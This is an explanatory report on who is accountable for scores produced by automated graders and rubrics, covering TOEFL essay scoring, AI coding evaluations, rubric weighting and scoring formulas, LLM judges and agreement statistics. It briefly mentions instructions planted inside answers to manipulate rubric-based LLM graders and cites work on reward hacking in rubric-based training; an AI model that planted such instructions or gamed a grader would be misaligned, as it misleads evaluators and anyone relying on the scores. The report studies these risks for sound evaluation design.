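# Accountability for Scores from Automated Graders and Rubrics

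## From an answer to a decision: graders, rubrics and scores

An automated grader is a computer program that turns an answer into a score. Some run tests on software, some compare a short answer with a stored key, and some newer ones give an essay to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, with instructions for marking it. The answer may come from a person, such as a student or job applicant, or from an AI model whose developer wants to know what it can do. People then use the score to make decisions, such as whether to admit a university applicant, reject a job candidate, or release a model.

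Accountability for scores concerns who must explain and justify a score when someone questions it. Several parties usually contribute to a score. Here, a grader is any person or system that turns an answer into a score. A rubric is a written list of what an answer must contain or avoid, with points or levels for each item. Each item is called a criterion.

### An exam essay

Universities use the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) to judge whether applicants from abroad know enough English. In one of its writing tasks, the test taker reads an online class discussion in which a professor asks for an opinion and other students take sides, then writes a short post defending a position. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how that post is scored in the version of the test that started in January 2026.

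Most of the work happens long before exam day. Test developers at ETS, which runs the test, write the prompt, and colleagues who did not help write it review it one after another. ETS staff also wrote the rubric, which describes performance on a scale from 0 to 5. They grouped trial responses by quality, wrote down what separated the better ones from the weaker ones, scored a fresh sample with the draft rubric and then revised it. ETS then built a scoring engine, a program that learns from human-scored answers to reproduce the scores people would give. The engine measures features of the text, including the number of sentences, similarity to the prompt, variety of sentence structures and grammatical errors. Training determined which combinations of features go with which human scores. The rubric therefore influences the engine indirectly, through the choice of features and the scores of the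 raters who applied it.

ETS also operates the engine. When the engine's confidence in a score is low, a human rater scores the post instead, and certified raters regularly review a random sample. Writing is worth 20 raw points, with up to 5 for the post, up to 5 for an email, and one for each of ten sentence-building questions. A statistical procedure adjusts for small differences in difficulty between test versions and converts the total into a band from 1 to 6, in half-band steps.

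ETS's part ends there, and the university compares the band with the lowest score it will accept. Suppose it asks for 4.5 in writing and an applicant has 4. If one more raw point would have raised the applicant to 4.5, then the difference between a 3 and a 4 on a single short post determined whether the applicant met the requirement. Yet the engine doesn't take any university's minimum into account, and the admissions officer may never see the post.

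### An AI coding task

Tests of AI models follow the same chain. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an invented example. An AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a file editor over many steps) must fix a security hole that lets someone get past a software project's login check by leaving the password field empty.

The task author writes the description and should also supply a reference solution, a working repair that proves the task is solvable and the graders accept a correct answer. Two unit tests, small programs that run the repaired code, check that it rejects an empty password and a missing one. An LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade an answer, applies a rubric for code quality. The example includes further checks for illustration, such as whether the security log recorded a blocked attempt,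 but Anthropic notes that coding evaluations typically rely on unit tests for correctness and an LLM rubric for quality. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real software faults, uses only tests.

Someone has to decide how to combine several grades into one. A strict rule requires every grader to pass the repair, while a weighted rule requires the combined score to reach a threshold. A repair that closes the hole with clumsy code fails under the strict rule but may well pass under the weighted one. The operator, who runs the graders on actual answers, also chooses how many attempts to count, because an agent's behavior varies between runs. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

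A percentage summarizes the results over many tasks. A product team may use it to decide whether to switch to a newer model, a benchmark's organizers may use it to rank models, and a developer may consider it before a release.

### Who acts at each step

Both cases involve the same roles, though different people fill them.

| Role | Exam essay | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Task author: writes the question | Test developers at ETS | Engineers or subject experts who write the task |
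| Rubric author: decides what earns credit | Test developers and researchers at ETS | Whoever writes the code-quality rubric, often the product team |
| Grader's maker: builds what does the scoring | ETS, using scores from its human raters | The author of the unit tests and the developer of the LLM that serves as judge |
| Operator: runs the grader on actual answers | ETS | The team that runs the evaluation |
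| Decision-maker: sets the threshold and acts on the score | The university | The team choosing a model, or the company releasing one |

ETS holds four of the roles and the university holds the fifth. The division of roles varies much more in coding evaluations. A company may take its tasks from a public benchmark, rent a judge model from a competitor and run both itself. It may also write the tests, run them on its own model and decide on the release without outside involvement. Public bodies can hold roles too. In the Texas school exams, committees of educators review the questions and the Texas Education Agency approves the scoring criteria, according to the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

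Reliability is how little a score changes with the grader, the run or the occasion. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. To count a grader's errors, researchers compare its scores with a reference standard, which is the best available judgment of the right score, such as an expert panel's. The reference standard can also be wrong. A false positive occurs when the grader gives credit but the reference standard does not, and a false negative occurs when the reference standard gives credit but the grader does not.

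### Kinds of grader

Unit tests check behavior. The test for an empty password runs the code with an empty password and checks the result, so it normally returns the same verdict every time and takes almost no effort to repeat. It cannot check anything its author did not think of, and a repair may pass while leaving another way in. Tests can also accept only some of the correct solutions to a task. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks such as building software from source, described a task that asks for a script without naming a file location, while its tests check only one location. An agent can write a correct script, save it elsewhere and fail, which is a false negative.

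Comparison with a reference answer is the oldest automatic method for marking short written answers. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, gives the example of a question whose answer is "oxygen." A senior examiner makes all the judgments beforehand, deciding which misspellings count and whether the chemical symbol does. The program then awards one mark to everyone who wrote the word and zero to everyone else. This works as long as the right answers look alike, but even numerical answers can differ in form. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results, the reference answer to one question was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% there. It scored 95% after a researcher found this and other faults and the team fixed them and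 ran the model in a less restrictive setup, though Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the grading.

For longer texts, programs can measure how many words an answer shares with the reference, but overlap is a poor guide to quality because it penalizes sound answers that use different words and rewards copying. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, reports that on legal summaries a common overlap measure correlated with experts' scores at only .13 to .21, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

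A scoring engine can score an essay that doesn't resemble any single reference answer, because it compares features rather than wording. On a sample of 1,914 TOEFL writing responses, the engine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of two human ratings, and the human ratings correlated at 0.85 with each other. That comparison slightly favors the engine, because an average of two raters is steadier than either rater alone. None of the writing features that Manna and colleagues list measures whether a claim in the response is true. Engines can also pick up biases from the raters whose scores they learn from. They need a set of these scores before they can be used. For its exams, Texas gathered 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

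An LLM judge with a rubric can start without that stock. Its instructions are in ordinary language, so it can apply criteria that no unit test could express. Anthropic's example for a customer-service agent includes whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria that physicians had agreed on, one model's agreement with physicians fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other. But an LLM judge may give the same answer a different score on a second run, and it can miss a fatal mistake even with a rubric. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a judge had both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The official committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. This is a small sample, but all three are clear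 false positives. LLM judges can also be manipulated in ways that a unit test for a password can't. In another study, attacks that planted instructions inside the answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across rubric-based graders.

In pairwise comparison, the grader, human or machine, picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale. Many such picks produce a ranking, which is how the website Chatbot Arena orders AI models. People seem to find this easier than scoring. In JudgmentBench, researchers generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practicing attorneys assessed them. The attorneys' pairwise choices closely matched the intended order (a correlation of .91), while their rubric scores barely did (.15). However, the generated answers differed in every respect at once, which real exam scripts seldom do. A comparison also cannot establish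 whether either answer is good enough, so a university with a fixed minimum standard could not use the result, because the best of a weak batch still comes first.

Human graders can recognize a good answer that nobody foresaw when writing the key, but they have difficulty agreeing on grades. For a study published in 1968, 17 professors of law in the US each marked one set of essays with no scoring guide to follow. The grades of any one of them had a reliability of .58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached .96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Nagl also cites evidence that grades rise with length and legible handwriting. Exam boards and AI developers still treat human grades as the standard for checking automated ones because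 they have nothing better.

### Why automated grading spread

Machines could mark multiple-choice papers cheaply long before LLMs existed, but multiple-choice questions and essays measure different things. In one experiment that Nagl cites, help from GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve their essays. Testing whether a student can argue, or whether a model can write a useful report, requires open text. No answer key can list every acceptable response, so for a long time grading open text meant paying people to read it.

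A redesign of Texas's school exams gave them six to seven times more questions that call for a written answer, which added to the pressure to automate scoring. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, with an automated engine doing the first scoring, according to The Texas Tribune. Testing programs also want faster results. ETS designed the new TOEFL so that scores would be ready within 72 hours.

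*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, compares the cost of human and automated grading. A person without special expertise took about five hours to grade 47 student essays, at a cost of $300. Using the same rubric, GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost about $0.19, and its scores were closer to those of expert graders. The human figures are based on only three people and RAND's own rate of $60 an hour; on a crowd-work platform, the cost would have been nearer $80. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the expert scores needed to check whether the model grades well.

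Automatic grading is very attractive to developers of AI models, who may test every new version on thousands of tasks. Anthropic's documentation for developers recommends using many automatically graded questions rather than fewer graded by hand, even if each automatic grade is slightly less informative.

A developer can also use the same score as a reward during training, to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. The grader then shapes the model's behavior as well as measuring it, and its mistakes can affect what the model learns.

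## Rubrics: who decides what earns credit

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still produce a misleading score, because the rubric's author has already decided what earns credit. For example, a law exam might ask whether a contract is valid. One examiner gives points for the right conclusion to test whether students know the answer, though a lucky guess would also earn them. Another gives points only for naming the legal requirements and applying them to the facts, which tests whether students can argue for their answer. Anyone who edits a rubric between two sittings of an exam, or two releases of a benchmark, therefore changes what the scores measure.

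### Types of rubric

A holistic rubric describes whole answers at each level, and the grader picks the level that fits best. The 0-to-5 scale for the TOEFL discussion post is holistic. An analytic rubric splits the answer into criteria, which the grader judges separately. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework for LLM grading that uses analytic rubrics by default. A grader who scores everything at once may let a good overall impression influence the judgment of every quality, which psychologists call a halo effect. Judging each criterion separately reduces that risk and lets a developer see which criteria the grader handles badly.

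Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the question. A generic rubric applies the same criteria, such as "the response is concise," to every answer, while a task-specific rubric is written for one question. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, uses task-specific rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations between a user and an AI model, each with its own rubric, and 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The National Law Review reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped write and check the criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an LLM judge decides separately whether a response meets each one.

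Writing rubrics this way is slow. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark on which each item, including its rubric, took experts about three hours. The rubrics are also hard to reuse, since criteria for one patient's chest pain don't help with another's rash. *Health-SCORE* (2026) proposes a compromise, with criteria specific to medicine but general enough to cover many questions.

Writing a rubric for each question does seem to help. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model using rubric scores as the reward, and question-specific rubrics worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria. Nagl reports that on German law exams, LLMs with neither a rubric nor a sample solution gave grades almost unrelated to the human ones. But when an LLM judge had ten general criteria and a sample solution, its grades correlated at .76 with the average of three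 human graders. So generic criteria can work if the grader also has other information about what the particular question requires.

### What a criterion should credit

Whoever writes an analytic rubric first has to choose the unit of credit. For law exams, Nagl recommends crediting each argument made and each legal requirement addressed. Giving points for the result alone rewards guessing and penalizes a student who reaches a different but defensible conclusion.

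Rubric writers must next choose how finely to divide the answer. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) told the professionals who wrote the rubrics to put exactly one requirement in each criterion, include all the information needed to judge it, and never penalize the same mistake twice. Independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But Nagl finds that splitting criteria into ever smaller items sometimes fails to improve grading, and suggests one step for each thing a good answer should do, with a few yes-or-no requirements under it.

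Yes-or-no criteria are easier to apply consistently than graded ones. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 invented chatbot conversations, an LLM judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with graded levels, such as helpfulness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one level. Because the test had only one yes-or-no criterion, it is hard to know whether the scale or the subject made the difference. Part of the advantage is also artificial, because a coarse scale discards information. If a student half explains a rule, two graders must each give full credit or none, and they can agree on the score even when both know it is unfair.

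### Weights and penalties

If every criterion counts the same, trivial merits can outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris. Another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, so it meets more criteria and scores higher. Overlapping criteria also distort scores, by giving credit for the same recommendation several times.

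The usual remedy is to weight the criteria. For PRBench, the experts first assigned each criterion one of six levels of importance, then chose a number within that level. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points cover what an answer must include to address the question, and those worth 1 to 3 points cover optional improvements. Criteria worth −8 to −10 points cover errors that make the answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

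Experts may still get the weights wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 human-written rubrics from two benchmarks for AI agents. They compared the weights with judgments of which criteria were essential, made by GPT-5.5 playing a panel of five kinds of expert. Of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, 10 gave more points to the less essential criteria. In the average rubric, an answer could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and keep 95% of the score. These results show a disagreement between human rubric writers and a model, and the rubric writers may have been right.

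Evidence also suggests that weights matter less than expected. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how they were combined. Neither weighting nor grouping the criteria consistently improved results, which suggests that rubric authors should work on the criteria first. But individual answers, like the one about Paris, can change rank even when the average over many answers stays the same.

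If a rubric only adds points, an answer can collect them by mentioning everything, right or wrong. PRBench therefore deducts points for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Benchmarks differ on whether deductions can take a score below zero. *NPCBench* (2026), a test of advice on a cancer of the upper throat, deducts two points for a major error and one for a minor error but stops at zero, so an answer already at zero can contain another dangerous mistake without scoring any lower. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, allows negative scores on the grounds that a wrong answer padded with fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one.

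### From verdicts to a score

Someone must then choose a formula that turns the verdicts into one number. For example, a rubric might have three criteria, worth +5, +3 and −4. An answer that meets the first, misses the second and contains the fault described in the third has a net total of 5 − 4 = 1 point.

Akyürek and colleagues set out the rule they took over from HealthBench, which divides the net points by the sum of the positive points:

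HealthBench rule: (5 − 4) ÷ (5 + 3) = 1/8 = 0.125

Developers who train models on rubric scores commonly use another rule. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the positive points earned to the penalty points avoided, and divide by the sum of all the points with their signs ignored:

Normalized rule: (5 + 0 + 0) ÷ (5 + 3 + 4) = 5/12 = 0.42

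The two rules diverge by different amounts for other answers to the same question.

| Answer | HealthBench rule | Normalized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both positive criteria, no fault | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets the 5-point criterion, no fault | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Meets both positive criteria, has the fault | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Meets the 5-point criterion, has the fault | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Blank page | 0.00 | 0.33 |
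| Has the fault and nothing else | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Under the normalized rule, a blank answer earns a third of the marks because it avoids the fault. That is odd for an exam but may be harmless in training, where a developer mostly cares whether one answer to a question scores higher than another, and both rules rank the answers to any single question in the same order.

The choice of scoring rule can change how models rank when their scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose model A gives the answer that scored 0.125, and model B's answer has the same fault but meets both positive criteria. On a second question, worth 10 points with no penalties, A earns 8 and B earns 5. Averaged over the two questions, B leads by 0.50 to 0.46 under the HealthBench rule, but A leads by 0.61 to 0.58 under the normalized rule.

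Rewording a criterion has the same effect as changing the formula. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their penalties positively, so "contains misinformation" at −4 would become "avoids misinformation" at +4. With that edit, the original answer scores 5/12 even under the HealthBench rule. Akyürek and colleagues, who know about this sensitivity, report their headline results with the HealthBench rule but use a normalized rule, equivalent to the one above, when they compare categories of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had only positive weights in their data, so the choice of rule made no difference.

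Scores also depend on smaller decisions, such as when to raise negative scores to zero. PRBench averages the scores of all answers, then raises a negative average to zero. The pseudocode for HealthBench in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging, but *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official protocol as allowing a negative score for a single conversation. If a model scores −0.5 on one answer and 0.5 on another, its result is 0 when negatives are raised to zero after averaging and 0.25 when they are raised before. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, as adjusting each response's score for length before averaging and applying limits only to the final average.

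The operator must also decide what to do when the judge cannot tell whether an answer meets a criterion. The software from Rao and Callison-Burch offers several options, such as leaving the criterion out or counting it as zero. If the judge in the example could not assess the 3-point criterion, leaving it out would raise the HealthBench score from 0.125 to 1/5, or 0.20.

In all of these comparisons the judge's findings about the answer stay the same, so the person who chose the formula, not the judge or its maker, has to account for the difference in scores. On a public benchmark that is normally the organizer, and in training it is the developer. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results without a formula, by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. That avoids arguments about weights, but nobody has written down how many small merits make up for a serious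 fault.

### Defensible alternatives, follow-on errors and fatal errors

Adding up points works best when every good answer takes the same route. Nagl gives an example from law in which good answers can take different routes. Question A is worth four points and determines whether question B, worth six, arises. A student answers A with a sound argument that makes B irrelevant. If the total stays at ten, the student can earn at most four points for a correct solution, but if it drops to four, the student gets full marks for less than half the work. The examiner has to write a separate path through the rubric, with its own points, rather than just mark B "not applicable", and should grade any route that nobody foresaw.

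LLM judges may not recognize an unusual solution by themselves. In a Thai study that Nagl describes, three examiners read the same bar-exam answers differently where the grading rules did not settle a point. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. The study covered disagreements between graders about the same answer, so it doesn't directly test unusual solutions, but it suggests that LLM judges fill gaps in a rubric with the conventional view.

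Suppose a student gets A wrong, and gets B wrong only as a result. Deducting points under B for this follow-on error would punish one mistake twice. The grader should judge B against the student's conclusion on A, and deduct points under B only for new mistakes. Each criterion should therefore state whether the grader should compare the answer with the correct law or with the student's earlier conclusion.

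Some errors should fail an answer however good the rest of it is, and a sum of points handles these errors poorly. On a rubric with 60 positive points, an answer that meets every positive criterion but commits a 10-point error still scores 0.83 under the HealthBench rule. The Polish judgments from the previous section, which an LLM judge marked highly and the official committee failed, show how large the gap between a score and an official decision can be in practice.

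One solution is a gate that the answer must pass. According to *InclusionMed*, PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if it passes every checkpoint. But one wrong verdict by the judge then fails a good answer. Nagl prefers to have examiners list the fatal errors in advance and attach either a deduction or a lower grade to each. Examiners disagree about what belongs on such a list, which is a good reason to settle it before anyone has seen the scripts.

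### Changing the rubric after grading starts

Some faults in a rubric show up only when real answers come in. A grader who quietly corrects one halfway through holds the first students to one standard and the rest to another. Nagl recommends issuing a new version, recording the change, and regrading every earlier script on the criteria that changed. Benchmark organizers face the same problem when they correct a criterion after publishing a ranking, because results from before and after are not comparable until someone reruns the old ones.

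An LLM judge can also drift when nobody edits the rubric, since it interprets the rubric anew for each answer. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the rubric into a detailed checklist once, then lock it and reuse it for every answer. They store the checklist with a hash, a short code, computed from the file, that would change if anyone altered the text. When they reworded the original rubric, their scores stayed more stable than those of other methods. People can use the hash to confirm that all candidates faced the same checklist, but somebody still has to compare the checklist with the rubric to make sure it is faithful.

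### How rubrics fail

Aich and colleagues sort the faults of rubrics into nine types:

- subjective language
- requirements that the grader has no means of verifying
- several requirements in one criterion
- missing criteria
- criteria that don't fit the task
- excessive rigidity
- redundancy
- criteria that are easy to satisfy without doing the task well
- badly distributed weights

To test whether such faults are detectable, the team damaged the 60 human-written rubrics, producing 720 faulty variants. They measured features such as how relevant and how repetitive the criteria were, and a simple statistical classifier identified the type of damage 75% of the time from changes in those features. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the rubric and the task, identified it 56.7% of the time. It recognized undamaged rubrics as sound in only 18% of cases. Some of the originals probably had real faults,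 so that figure may slightly understate its accuracy, but it gives little support for letting a model approve rubrics. The classifier also had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with the original, which a person checking a new rubric doesn't have.

Paying for a better judge model is unlikely to make up for a poor rubric. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model setups answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. Six setups using more expensive models gave nearly the same scores.

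Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin also removed the official answer, scores rose by about 7% of full marks and the judges agreed much less. This suggests that whoever writes the official answer largely decides what earns credit. However, no human marked these answers, so the judges could all have made the same mistakes. The essays also received nearly the same score whatever guidance the judges had.

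On German law exams, by contrast, a study that Nagl reviews found that the grading scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than the sample solution did, although the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. One plausible explanation is that a factual question usually has one correct answer, which an official answer gives in full, while a sample solution to a legal case shows one good approach and doesn't specify how to divide the points.

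There are also signs that some LLM judges' verdicts depend too little on the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the text of the criterion alone. It did better than chance, scoring above 0.8 on some measures. This may not be a defect, because some criteria are hard to meet, and a teacher could make similar predictions about exam questions. More worryingly, when they produced pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, the judge gave the two answers different verdicts in only 37.7% of pairs. When they reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

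The judge here was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, and another small model wrote the reversed versions. Lin's inexpensive judges were far more capable. The two results are consistent if a judge needs a certain level of ability to apply a rubric at all, and ability beyond that adds little. Neither study establishes where that level is.

A model can write a rubric and also apply it. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with rubrics from different sources and tested each version on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 34.8% with human-written rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that an LLM wrote from a reference answer. The score fell to 32.0% when the LLM had no reference answer. So a model can draft rubrics about as well as people can if someone has already supplied a good answer.

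This may not hold in fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is. Nagl finds that generated legal rubrics are worse than expert ones, and that grading became less accurate when LLMs elaborated on human rubrics. A sample solution doesn't specify the weights, the acceptable alternatives or how much a student can do in the time allowed, so a model that drafts a rubric from it has to invent them. Nagl wants the draft to label every such addition so that the examiner can confirm or reject it.

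### Ranking answers instead of scoring them

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that rubrics are the wrong tool for judging quality. In the study, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience recovered the intended order of quality far better by comparing pairs than by scoring with a rubric. Each comparison took them about 1.9 minutes, and each rubric score took 4.7 minutes. Pairs had the advantage at every level of experience, though it was smallest among the most senior lawyers. Eight different LLM judges also did better with pairs.

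Individual judgments were much less impressive than the correlations of .91 and .15 suggest. The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of comparisons, and that answer received the higher rubric score in 54.2%, where chance would be 50%. The study collected about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task, and pooling them turned the lawyers' modest advantage over chance into a nearly perfect ranking. Pooling did little for the rubric scores because they were barely better than chance.

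The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and collected another 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. A thorough legal answer often has to be long, so this association isn't all bias, but the experiment can't distinguish lawyers who noticed better analysis from lawyers who favored the longer document.

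The rubrics may also have contained the wrong criteria. The researchers created the quality levels by asking a model for more or less depth, precision, nuance and so on. When they compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics, which a legal AI company had supplied, evidently had few criteria that captured the differences. Better rubrics might have captured them, or such qualities may be impossible to list in advance. Yang and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results.

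Someone who fails an exam can learn from a rubric which criteria the answer missed and dispute a particular verdict, but even a perfect ranking would show only that other answers were better. This difference matters most where candidates have a legal right to reasons. A rank also depends on the other answers, so it sets no fixed standard. Neither drawback matters much to a company that only wants the better of two models, and JudgmentBench is a good argument for comparing pairs for that purpose.

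Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring can be combined. Nagl reports that on 205 student scripts from four US law exams, GPT-5 did about as well when it compared pairs of scripts using the professor's rubric as when it scored each script against the rubric. A grader could also compare each new script with older ones whose grades are settled, and give a reason for every criterion. That would provide both a fixed standard and an explanation, but Nagl found no study that had tried it.

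## Grader error: agreement, error rates and corrected scores

A grader can have a sound rubric and still apply it wrongly. Operators often describe this risk with raw agreement, the percentage of answers on which the grader and a human give the same verdict. It is simple to compute but can mislead, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on most answers even if neither reads them.

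### Agreement and chance

Suppose an expert and an automated grader each mark the same 1,000 answers. Each passes 900 of them, and they give the same verdict on 840.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 820 | 80 |
| Grader fails | 80 | 20 |

Although the grader agreed with the expert on 84% of answers, it caught only 20 of the 100 that the expert failed. The expert had passed 80 of the 100 answers that the grader failed, so most candidates who fail under this grader deserved to pass.

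If both had passed 90% of answers at random, they would have agreed on a pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and on a fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, or 82% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also depends on how common passes are. If each grader had passed half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Kappas from exams with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

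Kappa also combines two kinds of mistake that harm different people. Sensitivity is the share of answers deserving credit that receive it, here 820 out of 900, or 91%. Specificity is the share of answers not deserving credit that the grader marks as such, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Low sensitivity hurts candidates, through false negatives, while low specificity hurts whoever relies on the score, such as a hospital that buys a medical chatbot because of its benchmark results. Some researchers average the two rates into balanced accuracy, which is 56% here, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

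### Scores on a scale

Kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits pass-or-fail verdicts but not essay bands. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more, usually by the square of the distance, so that an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

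In a hypothetical set of 90 essays, an expert puts 30 at each of levels 1, 2 and 3. Grader X scores ten of the level 1 essays as 2 and ten of the level 2 essays as 1. Grader Y scores ten of the level 1 essays as 3 and ten of the level 3 essays as 1. Both agree with the expert on the other 70 essays, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.67. The average squared difference from the expert's scores is 0.22 for X and 0.89 for Y, and would be 1.33 by chance, so their weighted kappas are 0.83 and 0.33.

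For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders. It has several versions. Suppose an expert gives five essays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 marks, and the grader gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, and so is the intraclass correlation for consistency, which ignores a constant difference between graders. The version for absolute agreement is only 0.56, because the grader is always two marks too harsh. This doesn't matter if the marks are only used to rank the essays. But if the pass mark is 5, the expert passes three essays and the grader passes one.

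### Comparing LLM judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench has pairs of chatbot answers with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench has pairs in which people chose one answer and rejected the other. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.38 to 0.51, or 34 to 41 points lower.

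Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, can explain only part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie. If their kappa includes those comparisons, a judge that seldom declares a tie will have a lower kappa but the same raw agreement. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points. Readers of an agreement figure therefore need to know which answers the operator excluded.

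A judge's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, according to the study's tables, but the abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places. Some of this movement means little, because the judges' results on MT-Bench were so close that a tiny difference could move a judge several places. Their results on JudgeBench covered a range more than four times as wide. The benchmarks also test different abilities, and a judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at spotting a wrong calculation.

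A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison several times and in both orders, and measured how often the answer in one position won. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most stable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 between runs. It was also the most biased, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict in 37% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also very stable and had a milder form of the same bias. An operator who tests only whether a judge repeats its verdicts would rate both models highly.

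These judges were stable partly because the team set their temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's output, to zero. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges' scores varied between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst cases. Norman and colleagues cite work in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of one. They also suppressed the judges' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so their results may not hold for judges that reason before answering.

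The prompt also affects a grader's error, though more elaborate prompts are not necessarily better. In the RAND comparison of autograders, Dev and colleagues tried five methods on persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks and a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance between automated and expert scores, expressed as a percentage of the scale. Using a single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with their baseline graders. Having a model refine the rubric, or optimizing the prompt automatically, often added noise or overfitted the grader to artificial examples. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria also did consistently worse than simpler methods.

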